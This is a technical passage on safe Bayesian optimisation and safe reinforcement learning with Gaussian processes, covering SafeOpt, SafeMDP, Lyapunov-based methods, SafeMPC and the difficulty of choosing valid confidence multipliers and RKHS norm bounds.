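The argument also requires the engineer to know L. Sui and colleagues note that one can drop L and certify a setting when its own lower bound is at least h. Safety then requires only a safe seed and a valid band. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used this rule for the quadrotor to avoid having to tune L. With typical kernels, the rule can certify only settings near earlier tests.

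The band is valid only if the noise also meets the theorem's conditions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) extends both halves of the guarantee to noise that has heavy tails or varies from one setting to another. It replaces the usual noise assumption with a high-probability bound computed from noise samples. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann used the resulting algorithm to tune a controller for a simulated robot arm.

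The second half of the theorem needs the band to shrink as well as to be valid. The proof divides the run into stages, during which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage, the algorithm keeps testing the widest interval in Mₜ or Gₜ, so the widths fall. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next test enlarges the safe set or the set already includes everything in R̄_ε(S₀). Each enlargement adds at least one setting, so there can be no more enlargements than there are reachable settings. The number of tests in each stage depends on how fast the intervals narrow, and therefore on the information gain γ. Altogether, the guarantee takes effect at the first t for which

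t / (βₜ² γₜ) ≥ C (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²

where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of reachable settings and C = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ). (Sui and colleagues write β for what is here β².)

On a finite set of settings, γ eventually grows no faster than the logarithm of t, so such a t always exists, but it may be very large. With the values from the worked example for the confidence bound (β = 17, γ = 20 and λ = 0.01), 100 reachable settings and ε = 0.1, the formula would require about 100 million tests even if β and γ stopped growing. In practice SafeOpt often needs a few dozen. This half of the theorem therefore guarantees that the method eventually works but gives no useful estimate of when, whereas the safety half applies from the first test.

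### From settings to states

SafeOpt can test any certified setting next, whatever it tested before. A robot exploring a landscape has less freedom, because it must pass through other places to reach a new one, and it may enter a place it cannot leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts SafeOpt to this problem with an algorithm called SafeMDP. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next. Turchetta and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and that the rule is known and deterministic. The robot does not know the safety value of each state, so it models these values with a GP.

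A state must now pass three tests before the robot may visit it:

- Its safety value must be at least h, which the robot checks with the band and the slope limit as in SafeOpt.
- The robot must be able to reach it in one step from the current safe set.
- From there, the robot must be able to get back to the current safe set, by a path of any length on which every state has a certified safety value.

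The robot picks the most uncertain expander among the states that pass and takes the shortest safe path to it. The return condition ensures that such a path exists. The starting states must also be connected to one another by safe paths. A single starting state meets this requirement if the robot can stay in it. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every state along the robot's path is safe, including those it only passes through, and that after finitely many measurements the robot has certified the whole safely reachable region, up to the accuracy ε.

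Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation, on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars at one-metre resolution. The simulated rover could move in four directions and would fail on any climb steeper than 30 degrees, so they set the limit at 25. It could drive down into a crater without violating the constraint, which applied only to climbing, but could not have driven out again. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck in a state with no safe way out. When they removed the safety constraint instead, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action. A version that ignored expanders was safe but covered only a small part of the area. The experiment used a fixed multiplier in place of the theorem's, so it supports the algorithm's design more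 than the guarantee.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that actions have certain outcomes, which is a strong assumption for a rover on sand. Instead, each action can lead to one of several states with known probabilities. This requires stricter safety conditions. A state counts as safe only if the robot can reach it, and return from it to the initial safe set, without leaving the safe states. Shinde and colleagues also relaxed the method for continuous states and tested it on a real robot arm that pushes unknown objects. They still assume that the transition probabilities are known, but in many learning problems the robot has to learn them.

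### Applications and the limit on parameters

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot. They tuned two gains of a small quadrotor's position controller, scoring each pair by how well the vehicle moved one metre sideways within five seconds. The grid contained 10,000 pairs, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. In 30 flights the algorithm found a fast, smooth controller and never tested a pair that scored below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with an unstable controller, where its uncertainty was greatest. The experiment used β = 2, so the theorem did not cover it either. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists later uses of SafeOpt and its variants on rotational drives, a rotating pendulum and legged robots.

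There is less evidence for SafeOpt in medicine, where the case for caution is stronger. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* notes that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that sensitivity varies between patients, so no fixed range of settings is both safe and useful for everyone. Sui and colleagues evaluated SafeOpt on recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set, while a standard algorithm soon chose configurations below the safety threshold. The responses had already been recorded, so mistakes put no animal at risk. Fiedler and colleagues also cite a use in automated deep brain stimulation.

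All these problems have few parameters because SafeOpt searches over a grid. To find the expanders, it has to compare certified settings with uncertified ones, so it needs a finite list of both. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 settings, three give a million and six give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit at about three parameters.

A coarser grid makes neighbouring settings harder to certify, because the required margin is the slope limit L times the grid spacing. With L = 2 and a spacing of 0.1, a setting's lower bound must be at least 0.2 above the threshold to certify its neighbour. With a spacing of 0.5, the margin rises to 1.0, and the learner may be unable to move beyond its seed.

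Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, avoided a grid over the full parameter space by searching along one line at a time. Their algorithm first tests settings in a small ball around the best one so far to estimate which direction increases the objective. It then searches along that direction, where 300 grid points are enough regardless of the number of parameters, but the search may end at a local optimum.

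Kirschner and colleagues used this method to tune 16 magnets of a proton accelerator in Switzerland, subject to 224 limits on quantities such as beam loss. Exceeding a limit can cause the protection system to shut off the beam. At full intensity, the main version of the algorithm finished two runs without a shutdown, while a version that adjusted one magnet at a time caused one shutdown. Kirschner and colleagues had merged the 224 limits into a single constraint by taking the largest value at each setting, and had left no safety margin. They suspect the shutdown was caused either by noise close to a limit or by the merging, since the maximum of many smooth functions can have sharp corners, contrary to the assumptions of a GP with a smooth kernel.

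## Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning with a learned model

In SafeMDP, the robot knows where each action leads and has to learn only which states are safe. With a car, an engineer can usually list the forbidden states in advance but can't predict exactly where an action will lead. In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues addressed this problem by putting the confidence band around the dynamics. Their algorithm improves a policy through experiments and, with high probability, never leaves the region from which the current policy brings the system back to its goal.

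Let a be the action, because u will again stand for an upper bound. As before, the dynamics are the sum of a known physics model h and an unknown error g:

f(x, a) = h(x, a) + g(x, a)

The learner measures f by driving the system to a state x, taking action a and recording a noisy reading of the next state. The goal state is x = 0.

The safe region is the policy's region of attraction. Nobody can specify it in advance, because it depends on both the dynamics and the policy. A new policy that works better near the goal may have a smaller region of attraction, and a system that switches to it outside that region may never get back. The learner therefore has to certify each new policy before running it.

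### A function that falls at every step

Checking a region of attraction directly would require following every trajectory forever. With a Lyapunov function v, it is enough to check one step from each state in the region. This function is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Let V(c) be the set of states with v(x) ≤ c. If the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous and v decreases at every step from a state in V(c) other than the goal, then V(c) is a region of attraction. The state can't leave V(c), because v would have to rise above c, and it approaches the goal because v keeps falling.

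The theory takes v as given. For a mechanical system, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest kinetic plus potential energy as a candidate. Another candidate is the value function of reinforcement learning, the total cost a policy incurs from x onwards. Without discounting, v(x) equals the cost of the next step plus v at the next state, so v falls whenever that cost is positive. A badly chosen v shrinks the region the algorithm certifies but is not dangerous, because the algorithm checks that v falls.

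*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) combined a Lyapunov function with a GP to learn a region of attraction through experiments on the real system. It kept the policy fixed, while the 2017 algorithm also improves the policy.

### Checking a state with an uncertain model

The GP supplies a prediction μ(x, a) of the next state and a standard deviation σ(x, a). If the model is well-calibrated, the true next state is within βσ of μ. If v has slope at most L_v, then v at the true next state is at most

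u(x, a) = v(μ(x, a)) + L_v β σ(x, a)

When the state has several coordinates, distances are sums of absolute differences and σ is the sum of the coordinates' standard deviations. As in SafeOpt, the algorithm intersects each new interval with the earlier ones.

A state x passes if u(x, π(x)) < v(x). But V(c) contains infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues lay a grid over the state space, with every state at most τ from a grid point, and apply a stricter check at the grid points:

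u(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv τ, where L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

Here L_f and L_π are the slope limits of the dynamics and the policy. The margin L_Δv τ covers the possible differences between a grid point and a state at distance τ from it. The value v(x) can change by up to L_v τ. The policy's action can change by up to L_π τ, so state and action together move by up to (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then moves by up to L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and its v-value changes by up to L_v L_f(L_π + 1)τ.

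Suppose v(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, where its slope is at most L_v = 2. Let L_Δv = 6, which corresponds for example to L_f = L_π = 1, and let τ = 0.01. At x = 0.5, v is 0.25, so the upper bound must be below 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19. If the GP predicts a next state of 0.2 with σ = 0.015, the result depends on the multiplier:

| β | v(μ) | L_v β σ | u | Below 0.19? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Yes |
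| 17 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.55 | No |

Both rows use the same data. The first uses the multiplier that programmers often choose, and the second uses the value from the worked example for the confidence bound. Passing with β = 17 would require σ to fall below 0.0044. If σ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of nearby measurements, that would take about twelve times as many measurements.

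More computation can sometimes replace more data. With β = 17, the band for the next state runs from −0.055 to 0.455, where v is at most 0.21. So v falls at x = 0.5, and the bound of 0.55 is so high only because it uses the steepest slope of v anywhere on the interval. The value 0.21 is still above the limit of 0.19, but halving τ would raise the limit to 0.22, and the state would pass.

No amount of data is enough to pass the check close to the goal, because where v(x) is 0.06 or less (within about 0.24 of the goal in this example), the upper bound would have to be negative. The theoretical analysis therefore treats the initial policy's actions in its small starting region as safe, even if they fail the check.

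### Updating the policy and choosing the next measurement

The certified region is the largest V(c) in which every grid state passes, so a single failing state can limit it. For example, if x = 0.5 fails, the region ends before 0.5, even if every state beyond it passes.

Ideally the learner would choose the policy and c together to make c as large as possible, but Berkenkamp and colleagues describe this optimisation as intractable. Their practical algorithm first trains the policy by gradient descent on the predicted long-term cost plus a penalty, u(x, π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δv τ, summed over the grid. Since L_Δv contains L_π, the penalty also discourages steep policies. A state that passes easily can offset one that fails, so this step does not guarantee that every state passes. The algorithm then holds the policy fixed and computes the largest c that passes the check, and safety depends only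 on this second step. If the new region is smaller than the old one, the learner can return to the previous policy.

The learner also needs to try actions that the policy would not take. It may test an action a in a state x if x is in V(c) and u(x, a) ≤ c. This condition allows v to rise, as long as the next state stays in the certified region, from which the policy can bring the system back. For example, let c = 0.25 and β = 2, and suppose an action at x = 0.3 has a predicted next state of 0.4 with σ = 0.015. Then v would rise from 0.09 to about 0.16, but the upper bound is 0.22, which is below c, so the learner may try the action.

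The learner picks the allowed state-action pair with the widest interval for v at the next state. In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues consider only actions close to the current policy's, because measurements of very different actions rarely enlarge the region.

### Which guarantees need a Gaussian process

The paper's Theorem 2 states that if every grid state in V(c) passes the check, V(c) is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorem 3 extends this to the whole learning process, stating that with probability at least 1 − δ, every region the algorithm certifies lies inside the true region of attraction of the corresponding policy. Both theorems require Lipschitz continuity and a well-calibrated model. Neither proof uses a kernel, so the safety guarantee does not depend on a GP. Later algorithms apply the same reasoning to ensembles by assuming that the ensembles are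 calibrated.

Theorem 4 concerns exploration, so it also needs the error bars to shrink. For this, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that g has an RKHS norm of at most B and model it with a GP. As in SafeOpt's theorem, the standard of comparison is an imaginary learner, which here knows v at the next state to within ε for every pair it may safely test. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real learner certifies everything the imaginary one could, once the number of measurements n satisfies

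n / (βₙ² γₙ) ≥ C q L_v² (|R̄| + 1) / ε²

Here q is the number of state coordinates, |R̄| is the number of state-action pairs that a learner with perfect knowledge could reach safely, and C is the constant from SafeOpt's theorem. (The printed theorem divides by L_v², but the appendix proof multiplies by it.) Like SafeOpt's condition, this one can require a very large number of measurements.

Theorem 4 applies to an idealised algorithm that solves the intractable policy problem exactly and enlarges its safe set using Lipschitz constants. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

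### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright. The motor's torque is limited, so beyond a certain angle the rod falls whatever the motor does. The physics model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction. A policy optimised for this model pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region around the upright position.

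The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. The policy's value function served as v. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one but remained inside the true region of attraction. The learned policy performed much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

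This experiment also used a fixed multiplier of 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that this choice gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, rather than jointly for all states. But the Lyapunov argument requires v to decrease at every state in V(c), so separate guarantees do not certify the region. The experiment is evidence that the algorithm works on a system with two state coordinates, but it does not demonstrate Theorem 3. It used the local slopes of v instead of L_v, which sped up exploration without weakening the guarantee.

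### What the method costs

As with SafeOpt, the grid is the main obstacle to solving larger problems. With τ = 0.01 and coordinates between −1 and 1, one coordinate needs 100 grid points, two need 40,000 and four need about 26 billion. The number of points grows this fast because the distances in separate coordinates add up, so each extra coordinate also requires finer spacing in the others. The check does not have to run in real time, since the system can keep using an older certified policy until it finishes. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that larger systems would need a grid that is fine only where necessary.

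Every certified region is a level set of v, so if the true region of attraction is long and thin and the level sets are round, the learner will miss most of it. Theorem 4 does not rule this out, because the imaginary learner uses the same v.

The engineer also has to know the Lipschitz constants, and this matters most for neural network policies. In the example above, raising L_π from 1 to 10 raises L_Δv from 6 to 24 and the margin from 0.06 to 0.24. The upper bound at x = 0.5 would have to be below 0.01, but v at the predicted next state is already 0.04, so the state fails even with σ = 0. If the engineer underestimates a constant, the margin is too small and the guarantee no longer holds.

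Finally, the rule for choosing measurements assumes that the learner can reach any state in the certified region. The certified policy only drives the system towards the goal, so to test a state elsewhere, the learner needs either a separate way of steering there or someone to reset the system to that state.

### Planning with a guaranteed way back

Model predictive control (MPC) avoids the grid. At every step, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again from wherever the system ends up. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) developed a version called SafeMPC, for dynamics of the same form h + g, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. Instead of a Lyapunov function, they assume a known safe set and a backup controller that can keep the system inside it forever. For a car, the backup could be a simple controller that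 drives slowly along the middle of the lane.

SafeMPC predicts a sequence of ellipsoids that contain the whole trajectory with high probability. It computes each ellipsoid by passing the previous one through a linear approximation of the model, then enlarging the result to cover the GP's error bar at the centre, the curvature of h and the change in g across the ellipsoid. In one dimension, with h(x, a) = x + a and a slope limit of 0.1 for g, an interval of half-width l becomes one of half-width 1.1l + βσ. If the starting state is known exactly and σ = 0.015 throughout, the half-width after four steps is 0.14 for β = 2 and 1.18 for β = 17. Feedback can slow this growth, so each planned action includes a correction for the state's distance from the ellipsoid's centre.

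Every ellipsoid in a plan must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie inside the safe set. If the controller can't find a new plan at the next step, it follows the old one into the safe set and then switches to the backup controller. As long as the band is valid, the system can therefore always return to the safe set. The probability of ever violating a constraint is at most δ, however long the system runs. Many other MPC methods limit the probability of a violation only at each step, so a 1% limit allows an average of ten violations in a thousand steps.

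The number of planned steps, T, limits how far the system can move from the safe set. In simulated pendulum tests, Koller and colleagues found that T = 1 allowed little exploration, because the system could move only one step outside the safe set. Exploration was best at T = 4. At T = 5, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit in the safe set, which slowed learning at first. These tests also used β = 2.

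*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) measured what the return plan contributes. In simulation, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a target near the end of a rail. One controller planned for performance under approximate probability constraints, while SafeMPC made the same kind of plan but also required its first action to begin a two-step return plan. Each setting had six repetitions of eight episodes.

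| Steps in the performance plan | Failures without return plan | Failures with return plan | Final cost without | Final cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs are averages over successful runs. With short plans, SafeMPC was safe but hardly reached the target, while with 15-step plans, safety reduced performance very little. The comparison somewhat favors SafeMPC because Koller and colleagues designed its backup controller from a linear approximation of the true system, which a real learner would not have.

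### Newer versions

SafeMPC can be overly conservative because it assumes the worst error at every step independently. The unknown g is a single fixed function, so it can't be above the model's prediction at a state in one step and below it at the same state in the next. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, call this conservatism potentially prohibitive. They instead draw N complete functions from the GP and plan a single sequence of actions that is safe for all of them. If N is large enough, then with high probability at least one of these functions is within ε of g everywhere, so the plan needs safety margins only for ε and the noise. As the system moves, the controller discards functions that its observations have ruled out, which ensures that a safe plan continues to exist.

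The method still requires the norm bound B, and the number of functions N that the theory requires grows exponentially with B². Before any data arrive, N must be at least about ln(2/δ) exp(B²/2), and larger for small ε. With δ = 0.01, this minimum is about 480 functions for B = 3 and more than 10²² for B = 10. Prajapat and colleagues illustrate the method on a car model with 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions.

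Other work extends the controller's guarantees. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) updates the GP during operation and proves that, with a probability the user chooses, the controller always has a feasible plan, satisfies its constraints and converges. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) also bound the number of samples needed for full exploration and demonstrate their algorithm on a car model.

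*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) replaces the fixed safe set with one in which the system can stay with high probability. However, its band condition applies to each state separately, while its safety condition covers all times together. The paper recommends the usual multipliers based on information gain, which can close this gap if their assumptions hold.

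The most recent successor to SafeMPC reduces the GP's computing time, which normally grows with the cube of the number of data points. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) approximate the kernel with a fixed number of sine and cosine waves. They prove a confidence band that holds at all inputs and times, with extra terms for the omitted frequencies. In SafeMPC, this model explored a simulated pendulum about as well as a full GP, and its computing time hardly increased with the amount of initial data.

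Jagdt and colleagues also used the theoretical multiplier in place of 2, so the theorem's intervals are not always too wide to be useful. But their problem was easy. The physics model used a mass of 0.149 kg instead of the true 0.15 kg, the measurement noise was tiny, and the exploration runs they illustrate started with 400 safe samples. They set B to 20 after a separate procedure that used noise-free samples of the model error, which is the function the learner was supposed to discover.

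## When the Gaussian process guarantee fails in practice

A GP method's safety theorem applies only if the programmer computes β from a valid upper bound B on the norm of f. The quadrotor flights and pendulum tests used β = 2 instead, which was typical. In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues knew of no SafeOpt-type implementation with a valid multiplier, and the ones they list fixed β at 2, 3 or 4. The practice continues, and in 2026 Shinde and colleagues called a fixed β sufficient, citing two earlier papers.

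An engineer can't tune β by trial and error either, because a safe learner has no trial period in which violations are allowed.

### Tests with β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often the band with β = 2 fails to contain the whole true function. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements at random inputs and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set. On average, the band failed to contain the whole function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

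The standard deviation of this count was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average. So the band must have hardly ever missed for many functions and missed most of the time for others. An engineer has only one function and can't tell which group it belongs to.

The failures are unsurprising because these functions had a norm of 10. Even with noiseless measurements, the proof covers β = 2 only for functions with a norm of at most 2.

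A band that misses f causes harm only if its lower end is too high at a setting that the learner uses to certify others. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times with β = 2 on one function of norm 10, giving it a correct Lipschitz constant and a safe starting point. SafeOpt tested an unsafe setting in 2,862 of these runs.

That function was the worst of 100. Across all 100, 3.95% of runs broke the constraint on average. But SafeOpt's theorem bounds the failure probability by δ for each function separately, so the worst case is the right figure to compare with a δ of 1%.

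Many people have used SafeOpt successfully with a fixed β, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a whole sequence of tests counts as one run. Even if 28.62% of runs failed, a single run like the quadrotor's 30 flights would have no failures about 71% of the time. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as people use it in practice, is cautious but does not enforce a hard safety constraint.

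### Real-β-SafeOpt: a valid multiplier with an assumed norm

The most direct remedy is to compute β properly. Fiedler and colleagues did this with the formula based on Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. The formula needs the determinant of a matrix that grows with the number of measurements, but SafeOpt usually makes so few measurements that this takes little computation.

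The algorithm still needs B. In a simulation the true norm is known, so Fiedler and colleagues could test what happens when B is too small, correct or too large. They again used 100 functions of norm 10 with 10,000 runs each, and set δ = 0.01:

| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
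| B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the function's maximum.

With B = 2.5, the average failure rate is below the permitted 1%, but on the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, more than thirteen times the permitted number. An engineer who tried the method on a few typical functions could easily miss this.

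With the correct B, there were no violations in a million runs. But almost a third of the runs could not start exploring, and doubling B raised this to more than two thirds. The braking car shows why. With B = 10, it could barely certify the one speed it had tested. With B = 20, the error bar at that speed grows from 1.37 to 2.36 metres, which is more than the predicted gap, so the car can't certify even that speed. Tokmak and colleagues give an example in which a B five times too large leaves the algorithm with no setting it may test.

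An engineer therefore can't simply choose a huge B as a precaution. Real-β-SafeOpt makes the theorem apply to the code, but the theorem still depends on its main assumption, that B bounds the unknown function's RKHS norm.

### Why the norm bound is hard to know

An engineer may well know that a car's stopping gap changes by at most 3 metres for each extra metre per second, but the RKHS norm has no such physical meaning. For kernels such as the squared exponential, it sums all the frequencies in f, weighting high ones much more heavily. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into a number. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say it is impossible at present to derive a reliable bound from established engineering knowledge.

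Exact measurements of f can prove that B is too small, but not that it is large enough. The norm of the smoothest function through the measurements is easy to compute, but *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that it is only a lower bound on the norm of f. The true function may have a narrow spike between two measurements, which would raise its norm without changing the data.

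The right B also depends on the kernel. Take the single bump f(x) = exp(−x²/2). Under a squared exponential kernel with length scale l, its squared norm works out to

‖f‖² = 1 / (l √(2 − l²))

The norm is 1 for l = 1, about 2.7 for l = 0.1, and about 1.9 for l = 1.4. For l ≥ √2 ≈ 1.41, the bump is no longer in the kernel's function space, and the formula no longer applies. So if the length scale is 42% too long, no finite B is valid, even though the kernel is of the right type and the function is simple.

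### The wrong kernel

Engineers rarely know the length scale in advance. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes the usual practice of choosing the length scales and amplitude that make the recorded data most probable under the GP, then holding them fixed while computing the bounds. But the theorem assumes a kernel chosen before the data arrive. A safe learner's early data also come from a small region where f may be unusually smooth, so a length scale fitted there may be too long elsewhere.

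A length scale that is too long is more dangerous than one that is too short, because a long length scale makes the Gaussian process treat distant settings as closely related, so its error bars are too narrow far from the data. In the antenna experiments of *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a longer length scale increased both exploration and the risk of choosing unsafe settings.

Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt with Matérn kernels and a length scale four times too long. When ν = 3/2, this error can multiply the norm of f by up to 8, so a norm bound B of 10 might have to be 80. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since an average can't exceed the worst case, but both are around ten times the permitted 1%. A length scale five times too short mainly hurt performance.

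Fiedler and colleagues also used a squared exponential kernel on functions generated from a Matérn-3/2 kernel with the same length scale. These functions are too rough to belong to the squared exponential kernel's function space, so the theorem did not apply, but the results were almost the same as with the correct kernel. They suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel.

The choice of kernel can greatly affect a GP's error bars, and the kernel that predicts best can have worse error bars. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* compared kernels on a simulated system whose model error was a quadratic function. GPs with squared exponential kernels predicted this error well, but their error bars covered only about 34% of the outcomes. A Matérn-5/2 kernel predicted it less accurately, but its error bars covered 74.5%.

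### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should not depend on B at all. Their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), removes the GP from the safety check. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ that satisfies

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

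This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E in place of the GP's lower bound. Since f(x) can't be below y − E, the rule is safe with certainty, however the learner chose its tests. The learner still uses the GP to choose which certified setting to test next, so a bad kernel or multiplier can waste tests but can't cause a violation. The engineer is therefore free to tune β while the algorithm is running.

For the braking car, let L = 3 and E = 0.1 metres. The reading of 1.5 metres at 2 m/s then certifies every speed up to 2.47 m/s. SafeOpt with B = 10 has a lower bound of 0.12 metres at 2 m/s, so with the same slope limit it can certify speeds only up to 2.04 m/s.

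In the tests on 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%. That beats Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct B, and even SafeOpt with β = 2. LoSBO was certain to avoid violations, though, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%. They set E to twice the true noise limit because the learner might otherwise test a barely safe setting, get a reading below the threshold and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

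LoSBO has no exploration guarantee. The proof that SafeOpt eventually finds the best reachable setting relies on using the same band for safety and exploration, so it doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO sometimes fails to explore properly, though they saw no such cases in their experiments.

Removing the GP from the safety check also helps with problems that have more parameters. LoSBO's safe set is the starting set plus a ball around each tested setting, with a radius that depends on the reading. An algorithm can search each ball directly, without a grid. Fiedler and colleagues tested a version that does this, LoS-GP-UCB, on functions with up to ten parameters. On functions with one parameter, it performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt.

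LoSBO replaces the norm bound with a hard limit on the noise and keeps the Lipschitz constant L that the original SafeOpt already required. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so the engineer needs a physical reason to believe that the actual noise has a limit. As with B, data can show that L is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough. Tokmak and colleagues object that the noise limit and L are usually unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm.

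The objection holds for estimating L from data, but Fiedler and colleagues (2025) suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation instead. Other engineers can also dispute a proposed value of L. They could use tyre data and brake specifications to check a claim that a car's stopping gap never changes by more than 3 metres per metre per second, but not a claim that the norm is at most 10.

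### Estimating the norm from data

The other alternative is to keep B and estimate it during the run. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, start with a neural network that predicts the norm of f from the norm of the GP's prediction and the density of the measurements. They train it on artificial functions with known norms. To get a guarantee, they generate many random functions, each a weighted sum of kernel functions. They set some of the weights so that every random function fits the measurements up to noise, and draw the rest at random from a fixed range.

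The algorithm accepts B only if it exceeds the average norm of these random functions by a margin that accounts for their finite number. In an example with a true norm of 1, B had to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. Unlike a fixed B, this bound becomes less conservative as data accumulate.

By the theorem, B is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ if the random functions' average norm, in the limit of infinitely many functions, is at least the norm of f. This probability covers only the computer's random draws, not whether the assumption about the norms holds for the machine at hand. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions for which the assumption fails. They left proving that the resulting algorithm is safe to later work.

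*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* supplied the proof in 2025. Tokmak and colleagues generate 1,000 random functions, discard some of those with the largest norms (their settings allow nearly 80), and use the largest remaining norm as B. They assume that the norm of f is drawn independently from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. If so, it is unlikely to exceed B.

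Under this assumption, with 99% confidence over the random functions, every test is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ is the permitted chance that B is too small. They used γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, which gives about 89%. The guarantee allows a failure probability of about 11%, compared with 1% for SafeOpt with δ = 0.01. A smaller γ would strengthen the guarantee but require a larger B, which slows exploration.

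The norm estimate was too low for only two of 200 artificial functions. The algorithm also tuned two gains of a real rotating pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. It succeeds partly because it estimates a separate norm for small cubes around each tested setting. A controller can be stable at one setting and violently unstable at a nearby one, so the unsafe region may account for most of the overall norm, even though the algorithm is meant to avoid that region. Each cube also has its own grid, which let the algorithm tune up to eight parameters in simulation.

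The assumption that replaces B is hard to defend for a real machine. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that f is fixed by nature, that nobody can sample from nature's distribution, and that their method is essentially Bayesian. No experiment on a single car can show that its dynamics are a typical draw from the random functions a computer generates.

The modeller still has to choose how many bumps to use and how large their weights may be. With 500 bumps and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the norm can reach 500, but its root-mean-square value before any data arrive is only √(500/3), or about 13. If the true norm is 100, the early estimates will probably be far too low. The choice of weights is therefore an implicit guess at B, though later measurements can partly correct it.

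In 2026, Wenzel and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier method for estimating the norm of f that was both reliable and theoretically well founded. Their method measures f on finer and finer sets of points and computes the norm of the smoothest function through each set. These norms rise towards the norm of f, and if f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory gives the form of the rise. The method fits a curve of that form and uses its limit as the estimate.

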